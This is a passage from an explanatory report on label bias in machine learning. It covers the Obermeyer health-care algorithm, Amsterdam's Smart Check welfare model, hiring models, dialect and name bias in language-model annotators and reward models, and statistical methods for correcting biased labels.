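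The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but excluded race. Its label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year, used as a proxy for their need for care. This label was biased because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, even though no annotator had assessed the patients and every bill could have been correct. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were on average $1,801 a year lower than White patients'. The difference was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses.

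Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible causes. Poorer patients may struggle with transport or childcare, Black patients may have good reason to distrust the health system, and some doctors may treat them differently. The study could not measure how much each contributed. Prejudiced doctors may be part of the explanation, but spending would be a biased label even if every doctor were fair.

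The algorithm looked fair when measured against its own label, the cost of care. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared patients' health. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At a given score, Black patients also had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

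Simply counting the people selected would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the hospital automatically identified but only about 12% of the sample, so they seemed well represented. But Black patients were much sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic illnesses against 1.2 for White patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to swap were equally healthy. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

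The researchers then tested different labels by training three new models in the same way, again without race. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group chosen by the total-cost model and 26.7% of the group chosen by the chronic-condition model. The chronic-condition model was worse at predicting spending, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model's group.

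This is unusually good evidence about the cause, because the researchers changed the label but kept the patients and the training method the same. The increase to 26.7% is smaller than the simulation's, but the simulation used patients' actual health, which no model could know in advance. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that moving away from predictions based only on cost reduced the bias by 84%. Bias here means the number of extra chronic conditions that Black patients had compared with White patients at the same score.

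Doctors did little to correct the original algorithm. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. In the end, 1.3% of the sample joined the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this group with groups of the same size that other rules would have chosen:

| Rule for choosing patients | Black share of those chosen | Share of all active chronic conditions |
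|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The doctors' choices did not differ statistically significantly from random ones. Human review is a common safeguard, but here it had much less effect than training on a better label. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors were only partly responsible for the result.

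The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, in which case the true disparity could be larger. The study also relies on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra help. These limitations raise more doubt about which label is best than about the finding that spending understated Black patients' illness.

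Adding race back as an input would not have solved the problem, because the algorithm already predicted spending about equally well for both groups. In the synthetic records that Mhasawade and colleagues studied, adding race even widened the gap in health.

### Welfare-fraud models and Amsterdam's experiment

Welfare offices have records of whether past investigations found fraud or an error. Like arrest records, these findings depend on officials, who decide whom to investigate and may look harder or make more mistakes when investigating some groups.

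Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients on their risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch investigative newsroom, reported that the scores drew on people's mental health history, relationships and languages. Its 2023 investigation found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The city eventually suspended the system. According to Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, had never audited its own model for bias either.

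*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers normally made this decision, and more than half of the investigations they prompted found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and find more errors.

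The labels came from 3,400 earlier investigations by city employees. Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. To judge fairness, it compared how often the model flagged applicants from different groups for investigation when their applications had no significant problem.

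The first model failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way and found the opposite pattern. After it had adjusted the model, a pilot on live applications changed the picture again:

| Who or what flagged applicants | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
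|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Adjusted model, in tests | Neither | Not reported |
| Adjusted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The first model did not simply copy the caseworkers' bias. One possible reason is the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker suspicion than they required for others, investigators would find problems less often among the Dutch applicants. A model trained on those findings would rate Dutch applicants as lower risk.

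Biased findings could also explain the result. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that if officials had made more mistakes about an ethnic group, the model could wrongly learn that people in that group commit more fraud. Even accurate findings could have produced the gap if non-Dutch applicants made more errors on the forms, perhaps because of language. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In each case, the 15 inputs must have contained some information about nationality, even though the city had removed nationality as an input.

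The city reweighted the model's training data. Investigations that had found significant errors counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the person had a Western one. The model still did not use nationality to score people, but the city needed it to calculate the weights. In tests after the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch people equally often. It also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, presented the bias analysis as an advantage of the new approach.

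The Smart Check pilot began in spring 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, which caseworkers also reviewed. The system flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. Reporters who analysed the system also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not checked.

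Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. Reweighting may have overcorrected it, or the people applying in 2023 may have differed from those in the old investigations. Chance could also have played a part, since only a fraction of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged and the city divided those cases into still smaller groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had objected to reweighting because equal treatment of migrants and non-migrants overall does not guarantee fair treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in a particular neighbourhood.

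Amsterdam ended the Smart Check pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on the system and €35,000 on outside consultants. It went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the system, was uncomfortable that ending the project left this human bias in place. The city promised a report on the bias, but by 2025 it had repeatedly postponed publication.

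Hilde Weerts, who led the earlier work on unlawful proxies, thinks it is almost impossible to completely prevent algorithmic discrimination. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (Cursor, 2026), she argues that we can only really identify discrimination after it has occurred, and that governments should address its deeper causes. Amsterdam's model passed its main fairness test and then failed on real applications, which supports her first point.

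### A hiring model that improved on human screening

A model trained on past human decisions can also do better than the people who made them. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, by the economist Bo Cowgill, describes a field experiment in which a company trained a model on its hiring records and used it to screen applicants for white-collar jobs. The applicants it selected were 14% more likely than those chosen by human screeners to pass their interviews and receive an offer. They were also 18% more likely to accept the offer, and more productive once hired.

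The improvement came mainly from types of candidates whom screeners had judged inconsistently. Many had attended less prestigious colleges, lacked previous experience or had no referral from an employee. Cowgill argues that inconsistent decisions leave useful evidence in the records. If screeners usually reject people from a certain college but occasionally let one through, the company can see how those people perform at interview, and a model can learn that the screeners underrate them. If the screeners always rejected such people, the records would lack this evidence and the model would reproduce the bias.

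As in Rambachan and Roth's analysis, later results can correct the screeners' prejudice only if the people who judge those results don't share it. In Cowgill's experiment, interviewers decided who received an offer, and the productivity of the people hired was a further check.

The experiment is strong evidence that a model trained on human decisions need not be worse than humans. It is weaker evidence about discrimination against protected groups, because the candidates who gained most stood out for their education, experience and lack of connections. It also took place at a single company, where screeners happened to be inconsistent enough for the model to learn from their exceptions.

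### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to detect

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms could make discrimination easier to find. A recruiter may not know why she rejected someone, or may conceal the reason, and nobody can make her repeat the decision with one fact changed. Investigators can examine an algorithm's label, inputs and training data, and can score the same application under two different names. Kleinberg and colleagues add that this depends on the law requiring organisations to keep these records and make them available.

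*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) makes a similar case about disparate impact. Kim and Eisler point out that human decisions are opaque and produce noisy data, whereas researchers can reproduce an algorithm's outputs and measure its biases under controlled conditions. This could help plaintiffs in the United States, who generally have to identify the particular employment practice that caused a disparity. An employer's algorithm is easier to single out than the impressions of dozens of recruiters.

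The St George's case supports their argument. IEEE Spectrum describes discrimination as rampant in British universities at the time and says the school was caught only because it had written its prejudice into a program. The program gave the commission evidence that a committee's private discussions would not have provided. But the program had screened every applicant for about four years before the two lecturers reported it. Many staff did not know what it contained, and those who did had not reported the bias.

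In Amsterdam, too, access to code and documents let reporters verify the city's results and test for bias against parents. According to *The Limits of Ethical AI* (Lighthouse Reports), the city disclosed this material as soon as a reporter requested it, whereas other agencies had resisted similar requests for months or years. Building the model had also led the city to measure its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do. Bias is harder for a rejected job applicant to detect. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Dastin that applicants might never know an employer had used an algorithm.

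Even with full access to a system, investigators cannot tell from that access alone which label to trust. Obermeyer and colleagues had the health-care algorithm's inputs, scores and label, but they showed the disparity by linking the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results.

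## Audits of language models that supply labels

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now supply many labels that once came from people. Developers use them to annotate data for training or testing other models, and also turn them into reward models, which learn from people's preferences and then grade a chatbot's answers while it trains. In both roles, a bias in one model can become a systematic error in the labels used for the next.

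### Language models as annotators

A developer can label texts with a language model by sending it each text with a question, such as whether the writer sounds angry, and recording the answer. Some developers then train a smaller, cheaper model on those labels. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) describes one such method and warns that biased annotations could make the smaller model's predictions unfair. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) used a language model's labels to train a detector of biased reasoning. In one case, the language model labeled a piece of reasoning as biased because it mentioned group identities, but a human annotator who considered the context disagreed.

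Taking the majority answer from several language models may not help much. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other more than with human annotators, so they differed from people in similar ways. Choosing the model with the best accuracy score did not reduce the difference. The human labels could also have been wrong, so this result does not establish that the models were prejudiced. To test for prejudice, researchers have to change a cue to someone's identity and keep everything else the same.

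### Names and dialect in four million judgements

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. The test ran between January and March 2026 and covered 19 models from nine organisations, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

The first experiment used 211 short self-introductions, each with a blank for a first name. They included bland details, such as liking quiet evenings or routine, and did not mention education, money or leadership. Törnberg filled the blank with names typical of white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arab people. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about 39 traits, producing about four million answers. The gap for a trait is the share of "yes" answers with minority names minus the share with white names.

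Most gaps were only a few percentage points. On average, the models labeled people with Asian names intelligent 4.3 points more often than people with white names, but confident 3.6 points less often and sociable 4 points less often. They labeled people with Hispanic names poor 2.2 points more often. They labeled people with Black names aggressive and gossipy slightly more often, and self-disciplined 6 points less often.

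By contrast, all 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable, by 7.6 points on average, and people with Black names too, by 3.1 points. Asian names had a similar advantage in 17 models, while Hispanic names had none. Human employers have shown the opposite bias, as in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with CVs.

Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, trait and group showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests. Törnberg's case therefore rests mostly on how often the models' gaps were in the same direction. Every model was given the same texts and names, which weakens that agreement as evidence. The names may also suggest things other than race. Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which are among the Black women's names, might suggest an older person. Some gaps also did not fit a familiar stereotype, such as the lower anger ratings that 18 of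 the 19 models gave people with Arab names.

The second experiment used dialect. Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each in standard American English and in African American English (AAE). The AAE versions had the same content but added documented features of the dialect. The gaps were much larger than those for Black names:

| Trait | Black name instead of white name | AAE instead of standard English |
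|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 points | −77.4 points |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 points | −68.8 points |
| Hireable | +3.1 points | −30.5 points |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 points | −14.8 points |
| Poor | +0.5 points | +7.8 points |

All 19 models penalised AAE on the first three traits, although the penalty for professional tone ranged from 14.5 to 98.8 points. All of them also labelled the AAE messages as angry more often, and 18 labelled them as toxic more often.

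Whether the largest gap is an error depends on what "professional tone" means. Törnberg points out that AAE has its own consistent grammar, so nothing about the dialect makes it unprofessional. But many employers treat it as informal, and a model that predicts their reaction might be correct to label it that way. The study had no human annotators for comparison, so it does not show whether people would have judged the texts more fairly. Other labels are much harder to defend. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick associated 22% of the AAE versions with prison and none of the standard versions.

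Törnberg's sentences came from a list of grammatical features rather than from AAE speakers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a language model to translate 17,479 real tweets into standard English. Six open models gave the two versions different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. A translation can change a tweet's meaning, so the researchers also examined the subset of tweets whose label stayed the same after translation back into natural-sounding AAE. Gemma 3, one of the six, still changed its label for about 13% of these. The results show that dialect affects labels for real text too, but not that the changes always count against AAE.

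None of these tests trained another model on the labels, but the theory predicts the result. Llama 4 Maverick rated 81% of the introductions in standard English as hireable and 54% of those in African American English (AAE). If a firm trained a screening model on such labels, and the model could detect dialect but little else that helped predict them, its scores would be close to 0.81 for standard English and 0.54 for AAE. A cut-off of 0.6 would then accept everyone who wrote in standard English and reject everyone who wrote in AAE.

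### The cue that developers can see

Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias they could most easily check. Hiring discrimination by name is well known, and anyone can test for it by swapping the name Emily for Lakisha and comparing the results. Bias against a dialect is harder to spot. Training models to avoid name bias may have overcorrected their hireability ratings while leaving dialect bias in place.

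The experiments do not test this explanation because they did not compare the models before and after such training. Dialect might also have a larger effect than a name regardless of that training, because it changes many words in a text and can suggest class, region or informality as well as race. But that would explain a larger penalty more easily than a reversal, in which a Black name raises hireability and AAE lowers it.

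Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had found a similar split in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which compared how language models responded to mentions of race and to text in African American English. According to Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a text named African Americans, but made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested race. The difference was especially large in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Haq and Saldías also tested two newer models themselves and found that stating a race affected the answers differently from writing in a dialect.

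If a firm deleted applicants' names before a language model labelled their applications, then, going by Törnberg's averages, it would remove a 3-point advantage for Black applicants and leave a 30-point penalty for those who write in African American English. An audit that only swapped names would make the system look biased in favour of Black applicants before the deletion and unbiased after it.

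### How a reward model passes on a preference

A chatbot's developers cannot write down a correct answer to every question, so they often ask people to compare two answers and choose the better one. These choices are the labels for a reward model. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training fits the scores so that

P(annotators choose y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

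Suppose two answers have the same content, one in standard English and one in AAE, and annotators choose the standard one 60% of the time. The formula fits these choices if the standard English answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This can happen even if the annotators dislike no one, since they may just find their own dialect easier to read.

The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result:

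new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × e^(β r(x, y)),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 1, it now gives the standard one 60% of the time, just as the annotators chose. If β is 5, the share is 88%. A reward model that copies its annotators perfectly can therefore still produce a chatbot with a much stronger preference than theirs, much as a network exaggerated people's slight tendency to see faces as sad.

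### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models score AAE lower. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They used a program to translate the prompts and answers into AAE with rules for grammar and pronunciation, then checked how often each of 17 reward models gave the better answer the higher score.

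Every model was less accurate on the AAE versions, by 4 percentage points on average and up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, where someone asks for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher when the question was in standard English, but scored an answer containing a PIN higher when the question was in AAE. Mire and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too little AAE. If so, the cause would be under-representation rather than label bias, and more data from AAE speakers could help.

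All 17 models also scored standard English answers higher than the same answers in AAE, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in AAE, the gap was 0.34 to 0.85. The result for AAE prompts is the most relevant to a chatbot, because training compares different answers to the same prompt. Training on these scores would teach the chatbot to reply to AAE in standard English. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

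The preference was much less clear in text written by people. On 2,365 pairs of real AAE texts and human translations, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. The translation program may have caused part of the original result, since AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of similar translations at only about 3 out of 5. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models don't normally score. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than a general preference against AAE, although the evidence for it also depends on the translations.

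*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found inconsistent preferences. Ten reward models scored the correct answers to reasoning problems posed in standard English and in African American English (AAE). Eight gave significantly different scores on average, but the direction varied with the kind of problem, with higher scores for standard English on algorithm problems and for AAE on planning problems. All the differences were small. Because the test changes only the dialect of the question and keeps the answer the same, it provides little evidence about which answers a chatbot would learn to give.

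Reward models' preferences can also differ between protected attributes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that leading reward models tended to score sentences that contradicted racial and religious stereotypes higher than sentences that repeated them, but did the reverse for gender and occupation. Averaging across these attributes would have hidden both tendencies. Across 24 models, those with better RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes.

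### Following the bias into the trained model

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the stated race or gender in a prompt and had a widely used reward model score the same answer under both versions. The model scored the answer about 0.24 higher when the prompt said "white" rather than "black", and about 0.24 higher when it said "male" rather than "female". A biased reward model does not always produce a biased chatbot, however.

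That average difference has no effect on the chatbot, because the training method compares answers to the same prompt, and adding 0.24 to every score does not change which answer is best. But the reward model also gave a small bonus, 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, to answers the chatbot had written for that version of the prompt. This bonus affects training because it rewards the chatbot for answering the two groups differently even when their requests are the same.

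Demir and colleagues then used this reward model to train a small language model. They had first taught it to answer questions using 10,000 examples that did not mention people, which left it fairly even-handed but not very helpful. Training with the reward model made it more helpful, but also widened the differences between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Its written answers also contained more stereotypes and unprompted remarks about race or gender. Three other language models judged the written answers, so their biases could have affected that result, but not the yes-or-no result.

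This experiment doesn't trace the reward model's bias back to the people who supplied the preferences. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced bias from annotators' preferences through reward models to the output of models that generate video. In one dataset, annotators had chosen between two images for the same caption. When one image showed a man and the other a woman, they tended to prefer the man for 18 of the 26 activities with enough data. A developer had used a reward model trained on this dataset to tune a video model. Given prompts that specified a person's ethnicity but not gender, the original video model showed men about 74% of the time and the tuned one about 76%.

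The shift is small, and most of the imbalance existed before tuning. The annotators may also have chosen some images because the drawing was better. In a second dataset, they preferred images of women for 11 of 18 activities, so human preferences do not always favour men.

### Prejudice in labels or in pre-training text

Before a language model is trained on preference labels, it learns to predict words in a very large collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Prejudice in that text can produce the same behaviour as prejudice in the labels, and most audits cannot show which one caused it.

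Christian and colleagues separated the influence of the labels from that of the starting language model by training reward models on identical preferences but from different language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed during training but took about 100,000 comparisons to close, and with a third language model, Qwen, even that many were not enough. The study measured general values rather than attitudes to race, but it shows that a reward model's preferences do not all come from its labels.

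Dialect may work in a similar way. Elle tested nine language models that had only been pre-trained and found that all predicted AAE less accurately than standard English with the same meaning. After further training, versions of these models were still about 3 percentage points less accurate on reasoning problems in AAE. Haq and Saldías cite research that found AAE in no more than 0.18% of the documents in major pre-training datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it disproportionately. A language model that processes a dialect less accurately will also make more mistakes when annotating text in that dialect, even without any prejudice against its speakers.

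The audits also cover a limited range of people and models. The names and dialects are mostly American, and a name associated with a racial group in the United States may not have that association elsewhere. Törnberg's tests ended in March 2026, and several audits of reward models used older systems. Elle's tests included the more recent GPT-5.5, which also did worse on reasoning problems in AAE. Developers change their training methods with each release, so these gaps could differ in size in the models they now use as annotators, and the hireability gap could even differ in direction.

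## Trials of corrections and the legal limits on them

Developers can try to correct label bias by changing the labels, the inputs, the training process, or the way a finished model uses the protected attribute. They cannot work out the true outcomes from biased labels alone, so every correction needs something extra, such as a few trusted labels or an assumption about how the labellers went wrong. Most corrections also need data on people's group membership, and the law often restricts collecting or using it.

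### Finding biased labellers

A firm cannot reliably identify prejudiced recruiters by comparing how often each one accepts men and women. A gap may reflect a real difference between the applicants, and the comparison misses a recruiter who accepts the right number of women but chooses the wrong ones. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, propose comparing labellers on a small set of cases with trusted labels, perhaps from an expert panel. The labellers do not need to have seen these cases.

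The researchers first train a separate model to imitate each labeller. Because a model can add errors of its own, they adjust its cut-offs so that in each group it accepts c times as many people as its labeller did, with the same c for both groups and all labellers. They then apply every model to the trusted cases, calculate the gap between its true positive rates for the two groups, and rank the labellers by these gaps. If a model's remaining errors are unrelated to the true outcome, its true positive rate in each group is c times its labeller's. Every labeller's gap is then multiplied by c, so the ranking stays correct.

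Dong and colleagues tested the method with simulated labellers on four public datasets, using 400 trusted cases from each group. In one test, the labellers ranked people correctly within each group but held one group to a higher standard. The method's ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.77 to 0.98, but comparing selection rates usually did slightly better. In the other test, the labellers accepted the same share of both groups but misjudged certain members, such as older women. The method's correlations were 0.84 to 0.98, while those for selection rates were 0.04 to 0.48.

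In the second test, the method often underestimated the labellers' bias, so it is better at ranking them than at deciding whether any of them is fair enough. It also works only if a model can imitate each labeller. If a recruiter reacts to photographs that the model's inputs leave out, the model may miss his prejudice. He will also look fair if the expert panel shares that prejudice. The researchers have not reported tests on real labellers.

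### Finding wrong labels

Another approach looks for individual labels that do damage. An influence function estimates how the loss on test case k would change if training example j counted for slightly more:

influence of j on k ≈ −∇L(x_k)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x_j).

Here the gradient ∇L describes how the loss on one example responds to small changes in the model, and H describes how the average training loss curves around its minimum. A positive result means that example j increases the error on case k. A developer can average these scores over all the test cases the model gets wrong, then check the labels of the training examples with the highest averages.

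Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tried this on handwritten fours and nines after relabelling a fifth of the nines as fours. At one cut-off, the method caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. It worked much less well on chest X-rays, where the researchers had changed a fifth of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. Wrong labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correct ones scored highly too. The X-ray network had 11 million parameters, so it was practical to calculate H only for its last layer, which may explain part of the difference.

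Neither test involved planting errors in one demographic group. The method also needs reliable test labels to establish which predictions are wrong. Suppose the recruiters who labelled the training data also labelled the test set, and rejected a suitable woman whom the model accepts. Her acceptance counts as an error, and the search will trace it to the training examples that taught the model to accept women like her.

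### Keeping annotators' disagreement

On some questions, such as whether a tweet is offensive, annotators may disagree without any of them being careless, and a majority vote hides that disagreement. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) instead trained models with a shared core and a separate output for each annotator. On seven yes-or-no tasks, these models did as well as or better than models trained on a single combined label.

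Suppose seven of ten annotators mark a tweet in African American English as offensive, while three who know the dialect do not. A majority vote records only "offensive". A model with one output per annotator can predict the split, and a platform could send such tweets to a moderator who knows the dialect. But if the platform follows the majority of the ten outputs, it will reproduce the original bias. If none of the annotators know the dialect, there may be no disagreement to preserve, so telling annotators the author's likely dialect may help more.

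### Reweighting the training examples

Jiang and Nachum correct the bias during training. They assume that a biased agent has multiplied the odds of a positive label by a constant factor in each group. A developer can reverse this by giving some examples more weight, without changing any labels. If fairness means equal average scores, the procedure is:

1. Give every example the same weight and train a model.
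2. Calculate Δ, the protected group's average score minus the average for everyone.
3. Replace the group's coefficient λ, which starts at 0, with λ − ηΔ, where η is a fixed step size.
4. Weight the group's positive examples by e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and its negative examples by 1 / (1 + e^λ). Retrain the model and return to step 2.

In the worked example, where the labellers reject one in five suitable people from B, the first model scores A at 0.50 and B at 0.40 if group is the only input. The overall average is 0.45, so Δ is −0.05. With a step size of 1, λ rises to 0.05 and retraining raises B's score to 0.412. λ eventually settles at about 0.41, which gives each of B's 400 positive examples a weight of 0.6 and each of its 600 negative examples a weight of 0.4. The positive and negative weights each total 240, so B's score is 0.50.

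That score is correct only because the two groups are equally suitable. If 40% of B were suitable and every label were correct, the procedure would still raise B's score to 0.50.

Reweighting can also fail if it assumes the wrong pattern of errors. Suppose that, judging by their files, half of B's applicants have a 90% chance of being suitable and the other half have a 10% chance. The labellers wrongly reject one in five suitable applicants, which reduces the scores to 0.72 and 0.08. Reweighting restores the group's average to 0.50, but the two scores become 0.84 and 0.16. The strong applicants are still underrated and the weak ones are now overrated, because reweighting multiplies everyone's odds by the same constant and the labellers' errors did not change the odds that way.

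Jiang and Nachum compared their method with two others on five standard datasets and four definitions of fairness. Their method came closest to satisfying the definition in 15 of the 20 comparisons. The loss of accuracy varied a lot. Making average scores equal across groups raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5% on the Adult census data, but from 11.6% to 30.1% on data about crime in US communities. These error rates count disagreements with the recorded labels, so they do not show whether the models became worse at predicting the true outcome.

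Only one of the tests had correct labels for comparison. The researchers relabelled a random 20% of training images of handwritten digits as "2". An ordinary model trained on these labels was 88.2% accurate on correctly labelled test images, the reweighted model 96.2%, and a model trained on correct labels 97.9%. But the researchers had specified in the procedure that 10% of the digits should be twos, and a firm with biased hiring records has no such figure for how many women it should have hired.

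### Fairness constraints on biased labels

Developers can also train a model under a constraint, so that it makes as few errors as possible while treating groups equally by some measure. If the measure uses biased labels, the constraint may rule out the best model. Suppose a model accepts exactly the suitable applicants in the worked example. Measured against the labels, its results are:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
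|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants accepted | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 17% |

The false positives in group B are the 100 suitable people whom the labellers rejected. The equalised odds constraint, which requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates, would therefore rule out this perfect model. Equal opportunity requires only the same true positive rate, so it would allow the model.

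Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity can recover the best model from biased labels. If the labellers reject half of the suitable applicants in group B at random, an unconstrained model may reject everyone in B. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in group A, where the labels are correct and the errors would be obvious. Accepting the suitable applicants in both groups then fits the data better.

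Let r be B's share of the data, ν the share of suitable people in B whom the labellers reject, and η the share of people whose true outcome differs from the best possible prediction. If only the labels are biased, the best model wins when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0.

The first term reflects what the model would lose by rejecting the promising applicants in A, and the second what it would lose or gain by rejecting those in B. When the two groups are the same size, an η of 0.1 and a ν of 0.5 give a total of 0.35, so the constraint works, but an η of 0.3 and a ν of 0.8 give −0.16, and the constrained model rejects everyone in both groups. If B makes up no more than a third of the data and η is below 0.25, the constraint works unless the labellers reject every suitable person.

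The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that the best model accepts the same share of each group with the same error rate. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) show in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and that it still works if some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'. They attribute this to random rejections preserving the order of applicants within B. If the labellers reject one in five suitable people, everyone's score in B is 80% of what it should be, so a cut-off of 0.40 for B selects the same people as a cut-off of 0.50 would with correct scores.

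The guarantee does not hold if the labellers' rejections are not random. Suppose the 100 suitable people they reject in B are all graduates of one college, and they judge everyone else correctly. A model that rejects all of B's graduates from that college and classifies everyone else correctly matches the labels perfectly, so its true positive rate measured against them is 100% in both groups. It therefore satisfies equal opportunity, and training will select it over the fair model because it fits the labels better.

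Other corrections can fail when people are missing from the data. Blum and Stangl reject equal selection rates as a constraint because the constraint fails if the data contain too few suitable people from group B. They also describe a case where reweighting fails. A quarter of B is suitable, but the labellers reject half of those people, and two thirds of the unsuitable people in B are missing from the data. A quarter of B's remaining labels are positive, the same share as in group A. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, although half of the suitable people in B have the wrong label.

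### Removing or adjusting proxies

Corrections to the inputs try to prevent the model from working out who belongs to which group. Removing a proxy for group membership also removes any other useful information it contains. Sharma tested this on 2018 census data from California, using a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Education could serve as a proxy for race in this data, because 29% of people without a high-school diploma were in the census category "some other race", compared with 12% of the whole population. Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

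Sharma proposes adjusting the proxy instead. For example, the length of someone's credit history may reveal their age, but a lender could cap it and still use it to help predict repayment. A second model calculates a correction from the person's other inputs and adds it to the proxy. Training favours small corrections that make group membership harder to guess from the proxy. The lender needs data on race or age only to find the proxies and train the second model, not to score applicants.

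One setting of the adjustment reduced the racial category's highest share in any range of the education variable from 29% to 16%, while the model kept 77% of the AUC gain from education. A stronger adjustment reduced the share to 14% but kept only about half of that gain. Adding random noise instead lost much more accuracy for the same reduction.

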